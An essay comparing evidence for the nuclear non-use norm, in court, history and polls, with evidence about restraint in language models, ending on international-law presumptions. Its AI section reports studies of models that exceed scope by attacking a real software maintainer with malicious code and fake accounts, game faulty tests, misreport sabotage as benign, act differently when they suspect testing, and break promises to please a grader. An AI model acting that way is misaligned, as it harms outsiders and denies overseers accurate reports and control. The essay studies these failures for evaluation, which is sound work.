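
### Fifty years of non-use in court

In 1994 the UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether international law ever permits a state to threaten or use nuclear weapons. The Court answered in *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996).

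States that considered nuclear weapons illegal pointed out that nobody had used them since 1945. They saw this as an expression of *opinio juris*, a belief by the states that had the weapons that the law forbade their use. The United States, Britain and others replied that they had always reserved the right to use nuclear weapons in self-defence if an attack threatened their vital interests. They said the weapons had gone unused only because circumstances that might justify their use had not arisen.

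The International Court of Justice found states "profoundly divided" over whether the non-use of nuclear weapons expressed an *opinio juris*, the belief that a practice is legally required, and concluded that it could not find one. General Assembly resolutions had declared the weapons illegal since 1961, but many states had voted against them or abstained. The Court saw a tension between a "nascent *opinio juris*" and the "still strong adherence to the practice of deterrence", the policy of discouraging an attack by threatening nuclear retaliation. By eleven votes to three, it held that neither custom nor treaty contained a comprehensive ban on nuclear weapons as such.

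In 2023 the Court inferred a sense of duty from what states had not claimed, although in 1996 it had declined to infer one from the non-use of nuclear weapons. The difference is defensible, because several of the abstaining states had told the Court in 1996 that they did not feel bound to abstain.

But deterrence also gives a state a reason to hide any sense of duty it has, because an enemy that knew of it would be less afraid. Lawyers usually worry about the opposite, that a state will present caution as respect for the law. In January 1991, Secretary of State James Baker let Iraq believe that using chemical weapons would risk nuclear retaliation. According to his memoirs, he did so deliberately, and President George H. W. Bush had already decided against such retaliation. The Court's failure to find a sense of duty is therefore only weak evidence that no leader had one.

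The judges also held, by the president's casting vote, that using nuclear weapons would generally violate the law of armed conflict. But they could not decide whether it would be unlawful for a state to use them in self-defence when its survival was at stake. No nuclear state had used nuclear weapons in such a situation, so the record of non-use fits both an absolute ban and a ban with that exception.

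States without nuclear weapons later wrote the ban into the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which has been in force since 2021. Peace and Health Blog's *Advisory Opinion of the International Court of Justice on Nuclear Weapons* (2026) traces the treaty partly to the gap that the Court identified. No nuclear-armed state has joined it, so it shows what other states believe the law should be.

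### Four explanations

Political scientists disagree about the motive as much as the lawyers did. In *The Nuclear Taboo*, Nina Tannenwald (1999) calls the usual explanation, deterrence, "either wrong or incomplete". Fear of retaliation may explain why the United States and the Soviet Union never attacked each other, but not why the United States held back before 1949, when no other country had the bomb, or later against enemies that could not retaliate in kind. She accepts that luck played some part but thinks leaders also came to regard using nuclear weapons as wrong.

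Paul (2009), in *The Tradition of Non-Use of Nuclear Weapons*, argues that non-use is a tradition, which is a weaker claim than calling it a taboo. He argues that nuclear weapons have such terrible effects that any state that used them would ruin its reputation. Leaders who foresee this deter themselves, and their repeated restraint becomes a tradition. He thinks "taboo" is the wrong word because people do not discuss breaking a taboo, whereas nuclear states plan for nuclear war and have considered starting one.

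A fourth explanation is that the weapon has seldom been much use on a battlefield. The table shows what each explanation predicts.

| Explanation | If the enemy cannot retaliate | If the weapon becomes much more useful | What leaders should discuss in private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | They use it when it helps | They still abstain if the enemy can retaliate | Retaliation and escalation |
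| Little military use | They abstain until it helps | They use it | Targets and stockpiles |
| Reputation | They usually abstain | They use it if the gain exceeds the damage to their name | Allies and world opinion |
| Taboo | They abstain | They abstain, except perhaps to survive | Whether it is wrong, or nothing at all |

### What leaders said behind closed doors

Tannenwald's later book examines four American decisions about whether to use nuclear weapons: against Japan in 1945, in Korea, in Vietnam and in the Gulf War of 1991. The president used them only against Japan.

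President Truman told advisers in 1948 that the bomb "isn't a military weapon" because it killed women, children and unarmed people. Yet in November 1950, as Chinese troops poured into Korea, he told reporters that its use was under active consideration. *Containing the Atom*, a study of the official Paul Nitze and the tradition of non-use, recounts how the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, flew to Washington in alarm. Truman's generals also had practical objections, since they saw few good targets in Korea and wanted to save a limited stockpile for a possible war with the Soviet Union.

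The minutes of President Eisenhower's National Security Council are more revealing. In February 1953 he suggested that the area around Kaesong would make a good target for a tactical atomic weapon. His secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, complained that people drew a "false distinction" between atomic and other weapons. In March the two agreed that they would somehow have to destroy "the tabu which surrounds the use of atomic weapons". Dulles admitted that, given world opinion, the United States could not use the bomb at the time.

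Tannenwald relies on these remarks, and they are good evidence that the norm existed, because the two men found it a nuisance and had no reason to invent it in a secret meeting. The same minutes show that neither of them accepted the norm, and that they weighed it as one obstacle among others. In May the council approved plans that included atomic weapons if the war had to be widened, but the armistice came in July, so nobody can say whether Eisenhower would have carried them out.

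The evidence from Vietnam is more mixed. In 1967 four scientists advising the Pentagon concluded that tactical nuclear weapons would achieve little there and that American bases would be exposed if the other side obtained some. One of them, the physicist Freeman Dyson, later recalled that they undertook the study because casual talk of using the weapons had alarmed them, although their argument seems to rest only on usefulness. People who object to an act on principle may argue that it is useless because they expect generals to listen to that argument.

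In a conversation taped at the White House in April 1972, President Nixon told his adviser Henry Kissinger that he would rather use "the nuclear bomb" than another option they were discussing. Kissinger answered that this would be "too much". He may have meant that it was wrong, that allies would be horrified, or that the Soviet Union might react, so even a recording of a private conversation can leave the motive unclear.

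Before the Gulf War, General Colin Powell had a small group study what nuclear weapons could do to the Iraqi army. He wrote in his memoirs that destroying a single armoured division in the desert would have taken a considerable number of them, which confirmed his doubts about using them in battle. Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so fear of nuclear retaliation cannot explain American restraint. But the United States was also confident of winning with conventional forces, which might explain it.

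No case on Tannenwald's list rules out every rival explanation for American restraint. North Korea and North Vietnam had nuclear-armed allies by the time the United States was struggling to defeat them, so fear of retaliation could explain why it didn't use nuclear weapons. Iraq had no such protection, but it was much easier to beat, so the United States had less need for them.

### More reasons than a leader needs

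Leaders can also have several motives at the same time, each of them strong. In a simple model, a leader abstains as long as

military gain < expected retaliation + damage to reputation + moral aversion

Suppose a leader values the gain from using a nuclear weapon at 40 points, and weighs against it 50 points for retaliation, 30 for damage to reputation and 30 for moral aversion. The reasons against total 110. Without any one of them, at least 60 points remain and the leader still abstains, so no single motive is necessary for the restraint. But if the enemy cannot retaliate and the gain rises to 70, the other two reasons total only 60, and the leader uses the weapon.

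The International Law Commission's test allows mixed motives, so a lawyer need not settle which one was decisive. But an engineer or a general who wants to predict the next decision needs to know how much each motive influences it.

### Asking the public

Historians cannot observe what would have happened in the Korean War if the bomb had been more useful, but pollsters can vary its usefulness in hypothetical scenarios. Raising the stakes in this way helps distinguish a ban from a penalty. Washington Monthly's *Americans Don't Think That Using Nuclear Weapons Is a Taboo* (2011) explains that a belief that something is taboo should not change easily when its advantages and disadvantages change.

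Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013), in *Atomic Aversion*, gave a sample of Americans a mock news story about a laboratory in Syria where al-Qaeda was building a nuclear bomb. In the story, the United States could destroy the laboratory with nuclear or conventional missiles, and the estimate of civilian deaths was the same for both. The stated odds of success varied between groups of participants.

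| Chance that a nuclear strike succeeds | Chance that a conventional strike succeeds | Respondents who preferred the nuclear strike |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 19% |
| 90% | 70% | 39% |
| 90% | 45% | 51% |

When the nuclear missile had no advantage, 81 percent preferred the conventional one, but that share fell by 32 points, to 49 percent, as the nuclear missile's advantage grew. For about a third of the public, then, abstention depended on the conventional missile being good enough, so the 81 percent figure alone could make the taboo look stronger than it is. The 49 percent may include both people who would never use a nuclear weapon and people who would need a bigger advantage, and the experiment cannot separate the two groups.

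*Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (Sagan and Valentino, 2017) raised the number of civilian deaths instead. In its scenario, which resembles Truman's choice in 1945, an Iranian attack has started a war, and the president must choose between a ground invasion that would kill 20,000 American soldiers and a nuclear strike on an Iranian city to shock the government into surrender. About 56 percent of respondents preferred the strike when it would kill 100,000 civilians, and about 48 percent when it would kill two million. Support for a president who ordered the strike was nearly the same at both death tolls. The Harvard Crimson (2017) reports Sagan's figures as 60 percent for the lower death toll and almost 60 percent for the higher.

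Another group read about a conventional bombing that would also kill 100,000 people, and about two-thirds preferred it to the invasion. Support for the conventional bombing was roughly 11 points higher than for the nuclear one. This gap measures how much respondents minded the nuclear weapon itself, though most of them minded the deaths of American soldiers more.

Earlier polls had suggested a larger change since the war. War on the Rocks' *How Americans Feel About Going to (Nuclear) War* notes that 53.5 percent of Americans supported dropping both bombs on Japan in November 1945, and that approval of the bombings later fell. But respondents give up nothing by condemning an old decision, whereas the Iran scenario reminded people of what might be lost by abstaining.

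Dill, Sagan and Valentino (2022) later surveyed Americans, Britons, the French and Israelis, and concluded that Americans were not unusually willing to consider nuclear use. Schwartz (2024) surveyed people in the United States and India about nuclear strikes by their own country and by others. According to his summary for Lawfare, 37 to 54 percent supported nuclear use even when a foreign country was responsible, and support was no lower for a strike by an ally or partner than for one by their own government.

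Schwartz's results bear on whether concern for reputation explains the restraint. NSC-68, an influential American policy paper, predicted in 1950 that people in allied countries would disapprove of American nuclear use more than Americans would. If Schwartz's results hold generally, leaders may have overestimated that penalty. It could still have restrained them, because leaders respond to the reaction they expect. None of the targets in Schwartz's scenarios had nuclear weapons, so his results provide little evidence about support for a strike that might provoke nuclear retaliation.

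*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) describes a series of online experiments, begun in 2019, that vary the Iran scenario and examine political identity, gender and the wish to punish. The experiments found no general human attitude to nuclear weapons in war. People's attitudes depended a lot on the context and on the person. Average public opinion is therefore a poor guide to what a particular president would do.

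The public does not decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Washington Monthly's *Nuclear Testing* points out that no generals gave advice in the Iran scenario, whereas in a real crisis foreign-policy experts would probably object loudly as soon as anyone proposed a strike. Reid Pauly (2018) studied records of war games that American officials and strategists played during the Cold War, and found the players reluctant to cross the nuclear threshold. Their choices were also hypothetical, but they were closer to the people who would make the real decision.

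Respondents also risk nothing by their answers. Gelpi and Assaf (2020) criticised the earlier experiments for using invented scenarios with no real political stakes, and built their own around statements Donald Trump had made about nuclear weapons in the 2016 election campaign. The politics were real, but respondents still did not have to live with a war. The experiments are good evidence that the public will set aside its aversion to using nuclear weapons for a large enough benefit. They are much weaker evidence about leaders, who may follow a norm they would never name in a survey or a speech.

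### Iran in 2026

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February 2026 raised the question again for the White House. *Trump says he won't use nuclear weapons in Iran* (PBS News, 2026) reports that on 23 April President Trump said "We don't need it", because conventional weapons had already achieved what was needed. He added that nobody should ever be allowed to use a nuclear weapon. He therefore gave both a practical reason for restraint and a rule that would apply to everyone.

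What Trump said when he ruled out using nuclear weapons against Iran is not reliable evidence of his motive. Davenport (2026) notes in *Trump Dismisses Using Nuclear Arms Against Iran as Talks Stall* that he was speaking during a ceasefire, weeks after a threat to destroy Iranian civilization had raised fears of a nuclear strike. He had reason to calm people down. Hilotin (2026) reports in *Trump snaps at question about nuking Iran* that he ruled out nuclear use again in August, this time because there was "no reason for it".

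Pickaxe Mountain, an underground site linked to Iran's nuclear programme, is a harder test of that reason. Cook writes that, by some estimates, its core lies up to 100 metres down, where even the largest American conventional bombs might fail. Reuters' *Trump says US may need to strike Iran's Pickaxe Mountain* (2026) reports that Trump said in an October interview that the United States might have to hit the site and that he would not use a nuclear weapon in the war.

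Abstention in such a case is stronger evidence of a rule than abstention against targets that ordinary bombs can destroy. In early November, however, the United States had not attacked the site by any means. If it had used conventional bombs where a nuclear weapon would have worked better, it would have accepted a worse result to avoid using a nuclear weapon. Even then, the motive could be prudence. Analysts told Cook that a nuclear strike might encourage other nuclear powers to use their weapons and other states to acquire them.

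### When caution turns into a rule

The reputational explanation treats a leader's restraint as prudence, but it assumes that other people object on more than prudential grounds, because a state loses its good name only if they think it has done wrong. Dulles could treat world opinion as just a practical drawback because millions of people already regarded the bomb as a special kind of weapon. In Bicchieri's terms, a leader who holds back because of that opinion is already following a social norm. Paul's tradition is therefore closer to a taboo than the two terms suggest.

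In a 2005 article, Tannenwald considers how a theorist of self-interest would explain the taboo on using nuclear weapons. On this view, almost everyone benefits from a convention against using them because they are uniquely destructive and nobody can defend against them. Such a convention may begin as caution. Her own history gives a large role to protest movements and governments without nuclear weapons, which pressed for a prohibition while American leaders were still resisting it.

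The length of the record then became a reason in itself for continued restraint. In 1964 President Johnson told an audience in Detroit that for 19 years "no nation has loosed the atom against another", and that to do so now would be a political decision of the highest order. Truman could not have cited such a record in 1946. A leader who breaks a tradition also gives up whatever protection it offers his own country, so restraint becomes more valuable the longer other countries maintain it.

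According to Tannenwald, American officials at first saw the norm against using nuclear weapons mainly as a constraint imposed by others, but by 1991 many of them took non-use for granted. If she is right, non-use in the first years is evidence about stockpiles, targets and Truman's horror at what he had ordered. The 1953 minutes are evidence that others held the norm, and it makes sense to look for evidence that presidents had accepted it as their own only in later years.

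A rule that grew out of caution may still depend on caution. *How Durable Is the Nuclear Weapons Taboo* compares the norm against using nuclear weapons with the norm against strategic bombing, which governments supported before the Second World War and abandoned during it, and concludes that the nuclear norm is much more fragile than most analysts think. In 2022, American agencies evidently thought it could be broken. Bunn (2026) reports in *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* that they saw a 50 percent chance of Russian nuclear use if Ukraine's counteroffensive threatened Crimea.

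New weapons may provide a better test than any past crisis. *Nuclear Shibboleths* (2024) considers accurate, low-yield warheads that are supposed to spare civilians. If states have abstained because nuclear weapons kill indiscriminately, these warheads remove part of that reason, and leaders may become more willing to use them. Leaders who follow a rule against nuclear weapons as such should still refuse to use them.

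## What language models learn from examples of restraint, and what their own restraint shows

Researchers who study language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can vary conditions more freely than historians or pollsters can. They can put the same model in the same situation a thousand times and change only one thing it has been led to expect.

During training, a language model has to infer a rule from examples of restraint, as the delivery robot does. Once the model is in use, people have to work out why it refrains from some acts.

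### A hundred polite refusals

Companies often teach a model to hold back by giving it requests together with good answers and adjusting it until it tends to produce such answers. Suppose engineers use a hundred conversations in which a user asks how to pick the lock of a neighbour's flat and the assistant declines. At least three rules fit all hundred:

- Never explain how to pick a lock. An assistant with this rule will turn away a tenant who has locked himself out.
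- Never help anyone break into another person's home. This assistant will help the tenant, but it won't explain how to climb through a neighbour's window.
- Decline whenever a message mentions a neighbour. This one will refuse to say how often to water a neighbour's plants.

To make the intended rule identifiable, the engineers would have to think of the tenant, the window and the plants beforehand and include them in the conversations. Adding another thousand conversations of the same kind would not be enough.

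Training on people's choices between two answers also leaves the reasons for those choices unclear. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) points out that one choice may rest on several unrelated or conflicting reasons. Someone who prefers a refusal to a helpful answer may find the request dangerous or only think the helpful answer was wrong.

Anthropic, which makes Claude, met this problem when it tried to stop its models from attempting blackmail in staged tests. Training on prompts very similar to the tests greatly reduced the blackmail, but the model did no better in a separate assessment that used other situations. Training worked better with material quite unlike the tests, including conversations in which Claude advises a user facing a hard ethical choice, documents about Claude's principles, and stories about AI systems that behave admirably. Anthropic's impression is that teaching principles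 can be more effective than demonstrations alone, and that combining the two works best.

### Adding the reason

These training sets differ in many ways, so Anthropic's comparison does not isolate the effect of giving a reason. De la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, ran a smaller, better-controlled test. They trained a small model on mathematics problems with boxed final answers, then asked it unrelated questions, such as what gift to buy. In some versions, a fixed sentence came before each training answer.

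| Sentence added to the training answers | Other answers that the model put in a box |
|---|---|
| None | 10.3% |
| A neutral sentence about the set of problems | 62.5% |
| "I always put my final answer in" a box | 94.5% |

The model mostly learned to box answers to mathematics problems when it saw only the examples. When the rule was written out, the model boxed nearly everything. The rule's content does not explain all of the improvement, because a sentence that never mentioned boxes produced about three-fifths of it. De la Fuente and Conmy have no explanation for this. Other neutral sentences helped less, and the weakest gave 21.5 percent.

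The result probably arises partly because the model writes the sentence out of habit and then does what it has just announced. But the behaviour also spread when the sentence appeared at varying points in the answer, and it spread just as well when the training did not directly reward the boxed answer.

The added sentence states the rule without giving a reason to follow it. A further experiment comes closer to testing the difference between principle and prudence. De la Fuente and Conmy trained models on advice about food, pests and pets. One version justified its recommendations by the animals' suffering, while another gave ordinary practical reasons for the same recommendations. On 200 new prompts, models trained on the first version showed more concern for animals. So two models can learn from the same recommended conduct and generalise differently because the reasons given for it differed.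 The result is limited because the score measured the concern an answer expressed, so a model that had learned only to talk about suffering would also do well.

Neither boxes nor advice about pets involves a prohibition, but model spec midtraining, a method Anthropic describes, comes closer. Its premise is that demonstrations do not specify how a model should generalise. It therefore trains the model first on many documents that discuss the rules and the reasons for them, then on examples of following them. De la Fuente and Conmy studied models from this line of work in staged scenarios that tempt a model to commit murder or smuggle data out.

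The researchers found that later training on harmless, unrelated material could erase the restraint while leaving the model just as good at hard science questions. The restraint survived better in models that had read the documents first than in models trained on the examples alone. A clean record therefore applies only to the version of the model that was tested, and the company may have to test again after every update.

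### What a clean record is worth

Suppose testers watch a model *n* times and never see it break a rule. If it breaks the rule on a share *p* of occasions, independently each time, the chance of a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 100 clean runs, the testers can be 95 percent confident that the model breaks the rule less than 3 percent of the time, and after 1,000 clean runs, less than 0.3 percent.

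The bound holds only for occasions like the ones tested. Vaid (2026) illustrates this in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*. He gave AI agents programming problems in which one of the visible tests was faulty, so that correct code always failed it. He told them not to bypass the tests or write code that treated the test inputs specially, and to write "ABORT" and explain why if they could not finish honestly.

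In networks where agents could see their neighbours' code, all 3,055 submissions on one problem followed the rule, so the formula gives an upper bound of about 0.1 percent on the cheating rate. On another problem, in similar networks of the same model, cheating rose to 30 percent within a few rounds. Nobody could have predicted that rise from the clean submissions on the first problem.

Repeated runs may also be less independent than they look. Most of Vaid's groups of 84 agents consisted of six agents on each of 14 problems. If 84 clean runs count as independent, the bound is about 3.6 percent. But if cheating depends entirely on the problem, there are only 14 independent observations, and the bound is about 19 percent.

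Some violations are too rare for ordinary testing to find. Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents of unauthorised access to real systems, or about one in 47,000. At that rate, a tester with 1,000 runs would have about a 2 percent chance of finding one. Anthropic later found a fourth incident in a set of transcripts the search had missed. When no violations are found in *n* runs, the 95 percent upper bound on the violation rate is about 3/*n*. If the search detects only a share *d* of violations, that bound rises to 3/(*dn*).

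### Two models that never attacked

A clean record also doesn't show why a model abstained. In *Investigating models for misalignment*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, distinguishes between what a model can do and what it will do when it has the opportunity. AISI tested whether models would sabotage safety research and confirmed no cases of sabotage, but two of the models often refused to take part in the research. A model that refuses a task has no chance to sabotage it, so those refusals aren't evidence that the models would refrain from sabotage.

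An incident in July 2026 led to a fuller comparison. UK AISI had asked Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. UK AISI's *Incident Report* explains that such tests deliberately allow open internet access and turn off some safety filters. Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project unrelated to the test, and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs.

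The institute had not explicitly forbidden the models from deceiving outsiders. It said in a statement quoted by Cyber Daily that previously "it was not clear that such instructions were necessary" for models with alignment training.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) built 100 simulated scenarios in which a model fails at a hacking exercise and could get further by attacking an outsider. They also read the reasoning each model wrote as it worked. In the table, the Mythos and Opus models are Anthropic's and the GPT models are OpenAI's.

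| Model | Main reason in its reasoning when it held back | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Practical obstacles | 60% |
| Opus 4.8 | Practical obstacles | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | Practical obstacles | 0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Attack out of scope or harmful | 32% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Attack out of scope or harmful | 7% |
| Opus 5 | Attack out of scope or harmful | 1% |
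| Mythos 5.1 | Attack out of scope or harmful | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | Attack out of scope or harmful | 0% |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same clean record, but GPT-5.5 sometimes developed and tested an attack before it ran into obstacles, which Opus 5.5 never did. GPT-5.5 also attacked frequently in another experiment, a replay of the original incident. Its clean record is therefore stronger evidence of how hard the attacks were than of any rule. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that the reasons were often mixed and hard to classify, so the middle column is only a rough guide.

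### When the model suspects a test

Another possible explanation for Opus 5.5's zero is that the model recognised a test. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether a model behaves as intended) in only 2 percent of its runs, but later Anthropic models did so much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore cannot tell how much of the fall in attacks comes from better conduct and how much from models suspecting more often that they are being tested.

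By contrast, a model that thinks its targets are simulated may attack people it would otherwise leave alone. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89 percent of runs that its results were fabricated, so its 32 percent figure may overstate how readily it would attack on the real internet.

Some models now usually suspect that they are being tested. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in 96 percent of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. The report behind that post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of the properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening.

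Suppose a model commits no violations in 100 runs but writes in 96 of them that it suspects a test. If only the other four runs can show how it behaves when it suspects nothing, the upper bound on its violation rate in that condition is about 53 percent, rather than the 3 percent that all 100 runs would give. (With so few runs, the bound has to be calculated exactly.) Even in those four, the model may have suspected a test without writing it down.

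That calculation makes the worst-case assumption that clean runs are worthless as evidence if the model suspects a test. But a resident who notices the camera might have kept off the lawn anyway. Cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, distinguishes noticing a test from behaving differently because of it. Anthropic's guidelines allow Claude to notice a test but discourage it from changing its behavior as a result.

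Anthropic also checks a model's internal activity for signs that the model suspects it is being tested. By its scoring, awareness of a test shaped some concrete choice in 43 percent of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts and 36 percent of Opus 5.5's. Cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed. Without that estimate, a reader cannot tell whether to discount the clean runs slightly or almost entirely.

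### Asking the model

Lawyers who want to know why a state abstains look for a statement of its legal conviction. Testers can ask a model as often as they like. Järviniemi and colleagues asked a model and compared its answers with what it then did.

During long tasks, a model works from a summary of its earlier steps. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code and added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person who wasn't part of the exercise. They then either let the model continue the task from each edited summary, with a simulator in place of the internet, or asked it direct questions.

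After about four additions of information about the harm, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be harmful and out of scope, but it still attacked in every run, even with all 16. When the summary also contained an explicit prohibition, in a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

Six of the seven models in this experiment frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The size of this gap between what the models said and what they did depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in three models.

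Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that training may have taught the models to give good answers to direct questions without teaching them to apply those answers during a difficult task, but they lack the information about training to test this. The models' reasoning fits this explanation fairly well, since only 11 to 57 percent of the runs that ended in an attack, depending on the model, contained any explicit thought about harm to real people or systems.

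When Mythos 5 did address the question, it often argued badly. For instance, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although human programmers use such assistants too. All the clearly invalid arguments the researchers found supported the conclusion that the target was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable.

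Reading a model's private reasoning can catch some discrepancies that questions miss. In earlier tests, UK AISI examined cases where a model continued sabotage already under way. Claude Mythos Preview reasoned about sabotage but presented its work as benign in 65 percent of those cases, compared with 5 to 8 percent for two other Claude models. A tester who relied on what Mythos Preview told its users would have wrongly concluded that it had refrained from sabotage.

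A model's statement that an act is wrong is good evidence that it can recognise the act as wrong, but much weaker evidence that this recognition governs its behaviour. A better test of that is to change the conditions and observe how the model behaves.

### A teammate's accepted cheat

Vaid's experiments change what an agent sees other agents do, much as Bicchieri's test changes what people expect of their neighbours. Of the agents that worked alone on the faulty problems, 7 percent cheated. When agents could see that a teammate had cheated and that the system had accepted the result, 94 percent cheated. An observer who saw only the agents working alone might have concluded that the model had a fairly firm rule against cheating, especially since the instructions included one.

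The agent may have taken the accepted cheat as permission, or it may have learned from it how to cheat. Vaid ran variations that partly distinguish these explanations. The figures come from several experiments with the same model, so small differences between rows mean little.

| What the agent saw | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only the task | 7% |
| A working cheat, with no author or label | 20% |
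| A statement that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 44% |
| A teammate's cheat, which an AI reviewer had nearly always rejected | 34% |
| A teammate's accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |

Agents cheated more when they saw the unlabelled cheat, which showed them a method but gave no sign of approval. The statement about acceptance also raised cheating, although it offered only something like approval and no method. Neither came close to the effect of both together. The lone agents therefore seem to have held back partly because they did not know how to cheat and partly because they did not expect the cheat to be accepted.

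Vaid also looked for signs of permission in the internal activity of a small open model. On a scale where 0 meant working alone and 1 meant being told that cheating was allowed, the activity scored 0.49 after a cheat labeled as accepted and 0.35 after the same cheat without a label. The margins of error overlap, so this result adds little to the behavioral evidence.

Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, reported the faulty test in all 84 runs where it could see an accepted cheat. This is better evidence of a rule than inaction alone, because the model could see a method that worked and gave a reason for not using it. Its restraint is unlikely to come from ignorance or to depend on what teammates do. It is harder to rule out that the model suspected it was being evaluated, since the problems come from a published benchmark. The result also doesn't extend to every Claude model. Vaid notes that another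 team found an earlier one, Opus 4.7, copying teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

### What the grader wants

Some models may hold back because they expect approval for it. In reinforcement learning, a common form of training, a program called a grader scores the model's work, and training makes high-scoring conduct more likely. A model that is honest on principle and one that is honest to get a high score will behave identically as long as the grader rewards honesty.

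Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what models believed. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts in which the grader rewards finishing the task, while the leaders of OpenAI, which built the model, prefer honesty. They trained another copy on documents in which these preferences were reversed. They then gave both copies a task that could be finished only by breaking an explicit promise.

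The researchers used this indirect method for two reasons. When they stated the grader's wishes in the prompt, some models recognised a test and gave the answer they thought the testers wanted. When the documents described only one party's wishes, models tended to assume that everyone else wanted the same thing. Giving the grader and the company's leaders conflicting wishes removed that ambiguity.

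They applied the method to two stages in the training of OpenAI's o3, taken from a run that included no safety training.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward finishing the task | Broke it when the grader was said to reward honesty | Ratio of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | about 2 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | about 68 |

With the grader that favored honesty, the late model kept its promise 91 percent of the time, and someone who had seen only that case might well have inferred that it was following a rule. The other copy of the late model kept its promise 13 percent of the time. Both copies mostly did what they thought the grader wanted, even though they had read that the leaders wanted otherwise. The early model's behavior depended much less on the grader, so this dependence apparently grew during training.

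To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three models, one to please the grader, one the users and one OpenAI's leaders. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model was trained to please. The o3 results are limited to programming tasks and unfinished models without safety training, so they do not show that the released o3 keeps promises only for approval. They also do not show whether a model seeks the grader's approval as an end in itself or to avoid having its other goals trained away.

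Højmark and colleagues point out that the same technique could help measure other traits that are hard to measure when a model suspects it is being tested. A company could train one copy of a model on documents saying that people review all its work, and another on documents saying that nobody does. If both copies still turned down a chance to gain by cheating, that would be evidence, much like footage from a hidden camera, that the model's restraint doesn't depend on believing it is watched.

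## What to presume when the record does not settle the matter

A court has to decide its case even if the states' motives remain unclear, and the delivery robot has to choose on each delivery whether to cross the lawn or go around it. Both need a presumption to rely on until evidence shows otherwise. They could presume that an act is permitted unless someone proves a rule against it, or that anything no demonstrator has done is forbidden until someone shows that it is allowed.

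### Freedom unless a rule is proved

The best-known presumption of freedom comes from the *Lotus* judgment, which also refused to infer a duty from states' failure to prosecute. France argued that Turkey had to point to a rule allowing it to try Lieutenant Demons. Turkey replied that it needed no such rule if no rule forbade the trial. The Court agreed with Turkey: "Restrictions upon the independence of States cannot therefore be presumed." It added that the French approach would often paralyse national courts, because they could rarely cite a universally accepted rule in their favour.

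The judges limited the presumption of freedom by holding that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory unless a rule permits it. Judge Loder, in *Dissenting Opinion by M. Loder*, went further and held that a state's criminal law cannot apply outside its own territory at all. He called this a logical consequence of states' independence, not a custom, so in his view nobody had to prove it from practice.

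Modern law on jurisdiction is closer to a list of permissions. Serdy (2026) points out that, according to current textbooks, states have jurisdiction over events on their territory and, in a limited number of situations, over events abroad. He calls the idea that everything is permitted unless prohibited a caricature, because nobody believes that any state may try any crime committed anywhere.

One argument for presuming freedom in international law is that if a court overlooks a rule states want, they can correct the mistake by treaty. They did so after *Lotus*, when a 1958 treaty on the high seas reserved prosecutions after collisions for the ship's flag state and the accused officer's own state. The Convention on the Law of the Sea repeats the rule. A wrongly found prohibition is harder to correct by treaty, because the states that benefit from it can refuse to sign.

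### Tolerated, permitted or merely unregulated

In 2010 the International Court of Justice advised the UN General Assembly that Kosovo's declaration of independence from Serbia had not violated international law. The Assembly had asked whether the declaration was "in accordance with" international law, but the Court considered only whether any rule prohibited it. *Declaration of Judge Simma* (2010) accepted the answer but called this reasoning obsolete.

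He objected that the Court treated every act that no rule forbids as equally lawful, although such an act may be merely tolerated, or permissible, or even desirable. He also argued that international law may be deliberately silent about an act. He distinguished such silence from cases in which judges cannot tell what the law is. In 1996, for example, the Court could not decide whether a state may use nuclear weapons to save itself. A strict presumption of freedom would have settled that question in favour of the nuclear states, but the Court did not apply it.

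On the estate, the landlord may put up a fence tomorrow if he merely tolerates people on the grass, but not if the company has a right of way. Lawyers call toleration a weak permission and a right a strong one. Kolb (2025), in *Les coordonnées juridiques du principe du Lotus*, discusses both in asking when international law can be said to contain no prohibition. A failure to prove that a rule exists supports at most a weak permission.

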